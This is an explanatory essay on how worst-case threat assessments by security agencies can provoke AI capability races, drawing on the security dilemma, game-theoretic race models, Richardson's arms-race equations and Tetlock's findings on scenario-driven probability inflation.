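# Worst-case threat planning by security agencies and AI capability races

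## What is worst-case threat planning, and how could it feed an AI race?

Worst-case threat planning means preparing for the most damaging plausible threat instead of the most likely one. Police forces, intelligence services and defence ministries do it, and governments use the results to decide what to buy, which units to set up and which laws to pass. Planners' scenarios now include AI software that breaks into computer networks by itself, drones that pick their own targets, and criminals who use AI to automate fraud. Most of this planning is ordinary prudence, but the worry is that preparation can itself look threatening. If one government builds AI capabilities against a danger it fears, and a rival builds its own in reply, the first government has helped create that danger. The opposing view is that rivals build for their own reasons, and that a government that waits for proof of a threat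 ends up worse off.

### Forecasts, assessments, exercises and games

People use "forecast" loosely for several kinds of work that deserve different amounts of trust. In the strict sense, a forecast states that something will happen by some date, or gives a probability that it will, so later events can show it to be wrong. A threat assessment is an official judgement of what an adversary can do, intends to do, or may soon be able to do. A foresight exercise is a structured study or workshop that describes several possible futures without predicting which will happen. In a war game, people play the opposing sides and their choices determine what happens.

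Intelligence agencies write threat assessments mainly for ministers and commanders, often in secret. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee draws on analysts from across government. The UK Government has defended this arrangement as a way to give many officials a sound sense of what intelligence can and cannot show. Police agencies such as the European Union's Europol assess organised crime and terrorism for interior ministries and for police forces that must decide how to allocate officers and money. They also run foresight exercises on new technology for police chiefs and legislators. Defence ministries do all of this and also run war games, usually for the officers and officials whose plans the games test.

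War games have no agreed definition. NATO's covers any simulation of a military operation under set rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a narrower one, which requires that events and the players' decisions shape each other. The handbook describes a 1905 game in which Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time France had lost. The army then reworked its mobilisation and transport plans, and the ministry credits those changes with putting British troops in the right place in 1914. The ministry may overstate the benefit, because it was trying to revive war-gaming when it wrote the handbook.

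The organisers of a game or workshop may choose a scenario such as a blackout in the capital because it tests the emergency services. These scenarios have no probability attached, so a minister is mistaken if they read one as an assessment of how likely the event is.

### Why agencies lean towards the worst case

Analysts risk more by missing an attack than by warning of one that never comes, because they can expect an inquiry after a missed attack but can usually say that the warning worked if no attack happens.

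Let *p* be an analyst's probability that a threat is real, *M* the blame for missing it and *F* the blame for a false alarm. Warning is the safer choice for the analyst when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*M* + *F*). If a miss brings twenty times as much blame as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent, so an honest analyst will warn of threats that he or she thinks very unlikely. The country should want the same threshold if an attack would do twenty times the harm of an unnecessary precaution. Problems arise when the ratio of blame is higher than the ratio of harm, or when readers forget that a warning may reflect a probability of only about 5 percent.

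British intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is the standard example. Lord Butler's committee, which reviewed it in 2004, found "over-reaction to previous errors" in the assessments, according to a press account on Global Policy Forum's site. The committee saw a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become "prevailing wisdom". Where the evidence on chemical and biological weapons was ambiguous, analysts tended to infer that banned programmes existed.

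Rewards can distort a warning system as much as blame does. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Rodriguez that superiors judged KGB agents on how much they reported, so the agents sent in bogus data.

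Still, institutions do not always lean toward the worst case. The Admiralty's seven-day figure for the crossing was close to a best case, and it took a pessimistic exercise to correct it.

### The five steps

The path from a forecast to a race has five steps. Suppose two rival countries, Northland and Southland.

1. **An agency describes a severe threat.** Northland's police publish four scenarios about AI-driven hacking. In the worst, criminals with Southland's backing use AI tools to shut down hundreds of hospitals at once.
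2. **Officials overrate it.** Ministers remember that scenario and forget the other three. Within months they speak of the attack as something to expect.
3. **The government builds a counter-capability**, meaning a tool, weapon or programme to meet the threat that the agency described. Northland pays for an AI system that finds flaws in hospital software so that engineers can repair them. The system can find flaws in Southland's software too.
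4. **A rival reads that as a threat.** Southland's analysts cannot tell what the system is for, and they have their own reasons to assume the worst.
5. **The rival builds in turn.** Southland speeds up its hacking programme, and Northland's police cite this in their next report as proof that they were right.

The agency's own document is enough to show that it described a severe threat. Showing that officials overrated the threat also requires a record of what the evidence supported at the time and of officials going beyond it. The fact that the attack never came is only weak evidence that they overrated it, because the preparations may have prevented the attack.

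To show that the assessment led to a counter-capability, a researcher needs minutes, budget papers or testimony, and some reason to think the programme would not have gone ahead anyway. Stated reasons are a poor guide because officials cite threats to justify almost everything. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the spending by the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", listing China first, but it also cites thin stocks of munitions and slow procurement, which would require money whatever China did.

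Evidence of the rival's alarm has to come from the rival's own planning documents, internal debates or defectors. The rival's build-up counts as a response only if it departs from what the rival was already doing, so its timing alone is not enough evidence.

A break at any step stops the loop. If each step followed from the previous one 70% of the time, about one in four severe descriptions would lead to a rival's build-up. That is a reason to doubt any particular story of this kind, but not to dismiss the danger, because agencies produce many assessments. A build-up can also continue when a step is missing. If Northland's ministers had read the report correctly and still funded the same system, Southland might have reacted in the same way, but exaggeration would not have been the cause.

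### The dispute over the label "arms race"

An AI capability race is a competition in which each side speeds up its AI development because it expects the other to gain an advantage. Two countries whose AI industries grow fast only because each is serving its own customers are not in a race in this sense.

Many officials and journalists go further and speak of an "AI arms race". Pascal and Hwang objected to the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), and Scharre made the fullest case against it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, and that most of its benefits to a country will probably come from outside the armed forces.

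His other argument is that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. He uses the definition Michael Wallace gave in 1979, that an arms race is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and sometimes 20 or 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1 percent, which was "not even a priority", and that the real contest was over which military could learn to use the technology. A share of the budget is not a growth rate, but the argument still holds, because when AI is 1 percent of the budget, doubling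 it raises total spending by only 1 percent.

Most scholars seem to agree with him. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that they tend to reject "arms race" as a term for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, and to prefer "technology race". Hatz adds that a technology race could still include an arms race in military uses. Analysts at CEPA, a Washington think tank, stress that profit drives most AI development, and that there are so many possible measures of who is ahead that a careful selection can support any story. By contrast, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call arms race dynamics "already observable", and point to the spread of battle-tested AI and the exchange of know-how among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. None of this concerns budgets,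 so it does not meet Wallace's test.

The budget figures have changed since Scharre spoke. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, and puts the total request at 42 percent above the current budget. On those figures, funding this group alone would have raised total US defence spending by about 5 percent, roughly what Wallace considered a normal year's growth for the whole budget.

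Congress may not grant this request, however. All but $1 billion of the group's money depended on a reconciliation bill, which a bare Senate majority can pass. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged such a bill "likely off the table" after the November midterm elections. President Trump renewed his call for it a week later, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the full request as a long shot. The Senate's own bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That $3 billion is still thirteen times what the group had in 2026.

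Most of the original request would not have bought AI either. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, lists the same $53.6 billion under the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative. Of that, $44.8 billion is for buying drones, shooting down hostile drones, and supplying troops under attack, and only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy".

Wallace's other conditions are also in doubt. One country's budget cannot establish growth on both sides, and rivalry with China is not the only reason American spending is rising. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that any reconciliation bill would have to shrink to cover the hole that "Venezuela and Iran have created" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation*, 2026). So Scharre's 1 percent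 is no longer a safe guide to what the Pentagon wants. His conclusion still holds, but it may not for long. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Even if the objection were entirely right, much of the argument would still hold, because an AI capability race, as defined above, requires neither weapons nor a spending threshold. Scharre himself thinks that militaries adopting AI face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. He expects pressure to hand decisions to machines because they are faster, and to field systems before testing is finished. His example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers ran 33 of 103 planned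 tests of a dangerous airflow effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows what haste can do but not that rivals cause it. Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" supplies that link between rivalry and haste.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), who quote that line in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject even the word "race" because AI development has no finish line. Yet they think talk of a race may produce one, because each country sees the other's faster investment as hostile. This resembles the five steps, except that a slogan takes the place of a threat assessment. They offer it as a possibility and argue from the logic of the security dilemma, not from records of Chinese decisions. Their article also contains a rival explanation, in which one side's progress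 can speed up the other's without any fear. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. They say competitors had learned from o1 that the method worked.

### Three claims that people often confuse

Arguments about worst-case planning tend to conflate three claims: that planners exaggerate threats, that their exaggeration changes programmes, and that those programmes change what rivals do.

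Iraq is good evidence that threats get exaggerated, though analysts were not the only source of the exaggeration. The Iraq Inquiry, a later and larger British investigation, found that the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments used careful language to stop readers from putting too much weight on the evidence. In its September 2002 dossier, the government made the mistake of combining these assessments with material meant to argue for a policy. The public version of an agency's work can therefore inflate a threat even when the agency itself is cautious.

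An inflated threat may not change any programme, because ministers can ignore it or use it to justify something they had already decided to buy. Programmes can also change when the threat has not been inflated. British war plans, for example, changed after Grierson's war game showed a real shortage of ships.

Neither Iraq nor Grierson is evidence of how a rival would react. A government could exaggerate a danger and waste billions preparing for it while its rival took no notice, or it could describe a danger accurately, prepare sensibly, and still alarm its rival into a build-up.

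## Why would defensive preparations make a rival arm?

A rival can see roughly what a country is able to do but has to guess its intentions, so even purely defensive preparations can create a security dilemma. The political scientist John Herz coined the term. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group gathers power so that the others cannot attack or dominate it. Its power makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", so they gather power too. This can happen even if no group is greedy or mistaken. Herz treated worst-case planning as a result of insecurity, not as a blunder by planners.

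### How one state's safety becomes another's danger

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone but burglars, while states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but adds that Germany also had colonies and trade that the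 British navy could seize, which the British often overlooked.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not realise they are in one. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the NATO treaty gave any cause for fear to a country that was not planning an attack. Acheson said it did not, and that any country which complained should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of guilt. Leaders who think this way also believe that money is the only cost of extra weapons, so when in doubt they "play it safe" and buy more. This usual defence of worst-case planning fails whenever the extra weapons frighten a rival into a response that is more dangerous than the original risk.

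### Jervis's two conditions

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much stronger in some periods than in others, depending mostly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This depends on cost and timing. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If striking first brings a large gain, each side is under pressure in a crisis to attack before the other does. Leaders' beliefs about whether attack has the advantage can matter more than the facts. Before 1914 most European leaders thought it did, though trenches and machine guns would favour defence in the war that followed. They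 therefore raised their military budgets sharply in response to each other and hurried to mobilise.

When outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. It also gets some warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to buy different weapons. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that the two could be told apart, and said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that the distinction often can't be drawn, but offers some rough tests. Things that cannot move, such as forts, are mostly defensive, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. These tests can still mislead. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive because they can't be used until enemy planes arrive.

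Together the two conditions give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell attack from defence** | "Doubly dangerous"; Europe before 1914 comes close | A milder dilemma; Jervis places most of history here |
| **Outsiders can tell** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | "Doubly stable" |

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disagrees that the dilemma varies like this. He argues that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, a government would gain little by choosing its AI tools carefully, and the United States and China would compete even if every threat assessment were accurate.

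### Applying the conditions to AI

The first case is cyber operations. In the previous section's example of Northland's hospital software, Southland cannot tell what the program is for, because Northland chooses whether to repair or exploit a flaw only after the program finds it, and that choice leaves no outward sign. An attack that uses an unknown flaw depends on surprise, because the target will repair the flaw once it learns of it. By Jervis's test, this reliance on surprise makes the attack offensive, but Southland cannot see whether Northland is keeping such attacks in reserve.

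It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyber operations. Defenders have to fix every flaw, often on old machines that nobody has updated for years, while an attacker needs to find only one. But a software maker can run the same AI tools on its own code before releasing it, and each repair removes a flaw that any attacker could have used. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that AI could improve cybersecurity but also call AI a potent tool for undermining it. The balance probably differs between a large bank and a small hospital, and if so, governments cannot agree on a single answer that covers both.

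Whether surveillance alarms a rival depends on what it watches. Southland's generals have little to fear from cameras in Northland's own railway stations, and Jervis counted systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive. But two nuclear powers deter each other only while neither can destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. A system that finds hidden submarines or mobile launchers therefore threatens the other side's deterrent, even if its owner wants it only for early warning.

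Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite worry that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could find them reliably enough to make a first strike safe (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A defender can use decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and an attacker could never test the whole plan in advance. These are good reasons to doubt that a strike would work, but Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are visible may still build more missiles, or strike early in a crisis.

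A drone's range helps show whether it is defensive. Jervis notes that the United States and Israel would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. By that standard, a small drone that shoots down other drones over a city is close to purely defensive, while one that can fly a thousand kilometres is not. For drones between these extremes, much depends on software. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone picks its own targets, and a software update could change that overnight.

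The 1973 war also shows the danger of deciding too quickly which side a new weapon helps. Early studies suggested that anti-tank missiles, at $20,000 each against half a million for a tank, had given the advantage back to the defence. After closer study, Jervis could not say whether they had. Cheap drones have revived the argument. They help defenders by making it dangerous for tanks to advance, but attackers use them too, and the longer-range ones can hit airfields far behind the front.

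A more general problem is that nobody can count AI. Rendall and colleagues contrast it with planes and missiles, and expect rival governments to disagree about who is ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Nuclear programmes, by contrast, need special plants that outsiders can observe.

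In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree in one important case, arguing that a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be true of a government programme with its own data centres, but it is much less true while companies train the most capable American models and sell access to them. For now, AI seems to belong in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart, and the main dispute is over whether offence or defence has the advantage.

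### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

Reassurance should help if a rival is arming because it feels insecure, as in what political scientists call the spiral model. It could be a disaster if the rival is simply aggressive, as in the deterrence model.

In the spiral model, states that mainly want safety frighten each other into building up arms. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, meaning that sensible leaders can end up in a spiral without any misunderstanding. In the deterrence model, an aggressive rival exploits weakness, so building up arms keeps the peace. Each model is dangerous when applied to the wrong rival. The standard example is Britain in the 1930s. According to Jervis, the British had learned from the First World War to fear needless conflict, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and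 legitimate grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

Southland's response when Northland holds back can help show whether Southland is frightened or aggressive. A frightened rival should slow down once it trusts that the restraint is real, whereas an aggressive one should carry on or speed up. Southland's response to a Northland buildup is less revealing, because Southland might match it out of fear or because it is an aggressor that refuses to fall behind. Governments seldom try holding back, for understandable reasons, and a frightened rival may take years to be convinced.

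The subject matter of a rival's private planning papers is another clue to its motives. Planners who fear an attack will probably write about their own weak points and how much time they have left, while those who hope for gains will probably write about the other side's weak points and what they could take. The rival's response to an offered deal is also a clue. A state that wants only safety has good reason to accept an agreement that both sides can check and that leaves both safe, although it may refuse if it thinks inspectors will spy.

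Another test is whether the rival has more than it needs for defence. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany as it was, and asked why it wanted more arms. His reasoning was sound, and events bore it out. But Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others and so misjudge how much protection a rival might reasonably want. The test barely works for AI, because nobody knows how much AI a country needs to be safe.

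A rival can also be both frightened and ambitious. Jervis argues that in 1914 German leaders saw war as the best way both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence, so it is partly misleading to ask which motive drove them. China's motives for developing AI may be similarly mixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold. That is a prediction from the spiral model. China could also want AI for influence and economic growth, regardless of what Americans say.

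### Would each side race whatever the other did?

Game theorists use two games to describe the choice of whether to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers that neither race and races only if it expects the other to. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers stag to rabbit, but any hunter who expects another to run off after a rabbit should go after one too.

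A worst-case forecast that Southland will race makes Northland race too in a trust dilemma, where Northland would hold back if it expected Southland to do the same, but it makes no difference in a strict prisoner's dilemma, because Northland would race anyway.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They adopt the assumptions of those who want to race, mainly that the first country to get superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, rivals would have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and even if they kept control, a few people would hold enormous power over their fellow citizens. Both countries should therefore prefer that neither builds it.

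In their numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs match their table only if the first number in each cell is the column player's.) Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so a country should hold back whenever *q* is above 1/9, which requires little trust. But a planner who looks only at the worst outcome of each choice compares 0 for holding back with 1 for racing, and will always recommend racing.

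The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If that payoff is −100 instead of 0, which may be closer to how a defence ministry sees it, the country needs to be about 93 percent sure that its rival will also hold back. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate a similar point. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival will then build. If its intelligence agencies had put the chance of China building it at 8 percent, the government would have waited, by the same reasoning.

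In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) but leave open which game describes the race. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by taking less care over risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets the smaller amount *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. When both move at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.

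If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the loss is *c*. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, neither country has a reason to leave the baseline while the other stays there, which makes the game a trust dilemma (RAND calls it a coordination game). But if the rival is accelerating, both countries lose *c* anyway, so accelerating is always the better reply.

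One side's exaggerated view of the threat could lead both sides to accelerate. Suppose the prize gap *A* − *B* is 80, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 30. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is less than 30, so restraint can last. If Northland's officials overestimate the gap by half and put it at 120, they will expect a gain of 36 and accelerate whatever Southland does. Southland will then accelerate too, even though its own estimates are accurate.

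Abraham and colleagues do not work through a case like this because they assume that both countries have the same information and perceptions. They list this assumption as a limit of the model, and it is a serious one for threat assessment because disagreement about the danger is much of the problem.

In a model where countries choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AGI arrives, restraint can survive because each side can punish cheating by accelerating afterwards. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and restraint brings greater benefits in the meantime. It also requires each side to notice when the other accelerates, which brings back the problem of telling one kind of AI work from another.

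The two papers differ mainly over whether the shared danger outweighs the prize. Katzke and Futerman think it clearly does, at least for superintelligence. Nobody has measured the danger or the prize, so RAND's conditional answer is safer. Governments will act on what they believe in any case, and President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, puts nearly all the value on coming first.

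Planners can also misjudge the game by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum favoured building after comparing the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

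### How overestimates can feed a build-up

In these games each side makes a yes-or-no choice, but in a real build-up each side decides how much to arm and how fast. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, modelled this with a pair of equations after the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the armament levels of sides X and Y. In the equations, each side adds weapons in proportion to what the other has, cuts back in proportion to the burden of its own weapons, and adds a constant amount out of grievance.

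Richardson assumed that each side sees the other accurately. To add threat inflation, multiply what X sees by a factor *m* and what Y sees by a factor *n*:

dx/dt = k·m·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·n·x − b·y + h

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes them as mutual fear, and describes *a* and *b* as "internal brakes" such as expense. The grievances are *g* and *h*. A factor of 1 means the estimate is accurate, and 1.2 means it is 20 percent too high.

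The build-up settles at a finite level only if *ab* is greater than *kmln*, that is, only if the brakes together outweigh the reactions. This is close to Jervis's point that when defence is cheap, each reply is smaller than the move that prompted it. Jervis also thought Richardson's theory fitted Europe before 1914 well, because states then adjusted their budgets sharply in response to each other's.

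Let *a* = *b* = 0.5, *k* = *l* = 0.4 and *g* = *h* = 10, with time in years. If both sides estimate accurately, each settles at 100, where 0.5*x* = 0.4*x* + 10. The table shows what happens if the two sides start at 100 and then misjudge each other.

| Estimates of the other side | Final level of X | Final level of Y | Levels after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 100 | 100 | 100 each |
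| Both 20% too high | 500 | 500 | about 173 each |
| Both 25% too high | no limit | no limit | 200 each |
| Only X's is 25% too high | 200 | 180 | about 144 and 130 |
| Both 20 units too high | 180 | 180 | about 151 each |

If each side overestimates the other by 20 percent, the final level of arms is five times what it would be with accurate estimates, and at 25 percent arms grow without limit. The errors compound because X overestimates Y and builds more, and Y then overestimates the larger X and does the same. At 20 percent, the restraints on building are only slightly stronger than each side's reaction to the other.

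In the fourth case, Y almost doubles its forces even though it judges X correctly. It is responding to real weapons, which X built for a bad reason. An investigator who looked only at Y's intelligence files would find no mistake in them.

The last row shows that the kind of error matters as well as its size. Twenty units is 20 percent of 100, so both sides begin to build at the same speed as in the second row. But a fixed error stays at 20 units, while a percentage error grows with the rival's forces. The fixed error acts like an extra grievance of 8 a year on each side. It raises the final level to 180, but however large it is, it cannot make the system unstable. An agency makes a fixed error if it always allows for one hidden laboratory. Assuming that a rival hides a fifth of everything it has is a percentage error, which is much more dangerous.

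An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart in time. After ten years, the three mutual errors have produced levels of about 151, 173 and 200, and all three look like an arms race, though only one would keep rising without limit.

With these numbers, the build-up settles only if the product of *m* and *n* stays below about 1.56. If Y's estimates are accurate, X can overestimate by up to about 56 percent before the build-up stops settling. If X overestimates by 25 percent and Y underestimates by 20 percent, the errors nearly cancel and the two sides settle at about 111 and 91. A sceptical intelligence service on one side can therefore limit the build-up on both.

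These numbers are illustrative and put the system near its tipping point. Nobody has estimated *k* or *m* for AI, or even found a unit for *x*. If *k* and *l* were 0.2 instead of 0.4, both sides would settle at about 33 with accurate estimates, and would still level off at 100 if each saw double what the other had. So the arithmetic shows that modest exaggeration can have large effects, but not that it usually does.

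The equations also omit budgets, so "no limit" means only that fear does not set one. In practice, legislatures or shortages of chips and electricity would. The equations omit learning too, but a real agency sometimes discovers that it was wrong, and *m* then falls.

The equations also leave out each side's aims, which is a bigger gap. Richardson assumed that more weapons on one side always lead to more on the other, so his version cannot be used as evidence for the spiral model against the deterrence model. A believer in deterrence would make *l* negative, so that Y backs down as X gets stronger. The system would then always settle, however badly either side overestimated the other.

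A positive *k* can reflect learning from a rival rather than fear of it. Arbel and Tokson give the example of DeepSeek learning from OpenAI's o1, which would look the same in these equations as a response driven by fear.

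## Does imagining a threat make officials overrate it?

Psychologists have measured how much people raise their estimate of an event's probability after picturing it in detail. This effect roughly resembles the overestimates in Richardson's equations. Experts are at least as prone to it as other people. There is much less evidence about officials at work, whose careers and budgets may also depend on what they predict.

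### Tetlock's experiments on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years scoring political experts' predictions and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also tested a method that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence, in which clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story of how each could come about. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

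The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and for Canada their totals averaged 158 percent. Tetlock, whom Caplan quotes, says this happens because the stories become vivid. An expert who imagines Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario and Alberta considering joining the United States finds it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

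Tetlock also compared specialists with "dilettantes", his name for well-informed professionals from other fields. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the specialists inflated their probabilities more. The effect was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. It was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views. Foxes had done better in nearly all his other tests than "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory. Hedgehogs were less affected here because they tended to dismiss the strange scenarios.

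The probabilities added up to 158 percent, and dividing each by 1.58 would not recover the original odds, because scenarios of change had gained more than the status quo. When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes shifted towards the probabilities they had reached during the exercise.

Probabilities that total 158 percent are a mistake whatever happened to Canada, but it is less clear that the exercise made the experts less accurate. Caplan writes that they raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, while LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. LeCompte's caution seems right, because two countries are a small sample and the outcome in Canada was close. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only 50.6 to 49.4 percent, and a different result would have made the same experts look far-sighted.

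### Vivid events and divided outcomes

The first of two mechanisms in these experiments is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can picture it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1973 that the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind can "serve as a clue to the likelihood of the event". In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and on average this group gave a higher probability. That cannot be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

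In the other mechanism, people divide an outcome into separate stories and estimate the probability of each. These estimates usually add up to more than the probability they gave the outcome as a whole, because each story reminds them of a route they had overlooked, and they rarely lower their other estimates to compensate.

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI-driven attack will shut down many of Northland's hospitals in the next five years. They then attend a workshop on who might carry out the first such attack.

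| Outcome | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals with Southland's backing | | 6% |
| A gang seeking ransom | | 6% |
| A disgruntled employee | | 4% |
| An AI tool that its makers lose control of | | 4% |
| *Any such attack* | *10%* | *20%* |
| No such attack | 90% | 90% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **110%** |

Together, the four new figures double the chance of an attack, though none looks alarming by itself. Scaling all the figures down to total 100 percent would still leave the chance of an attack at about 18 percent.

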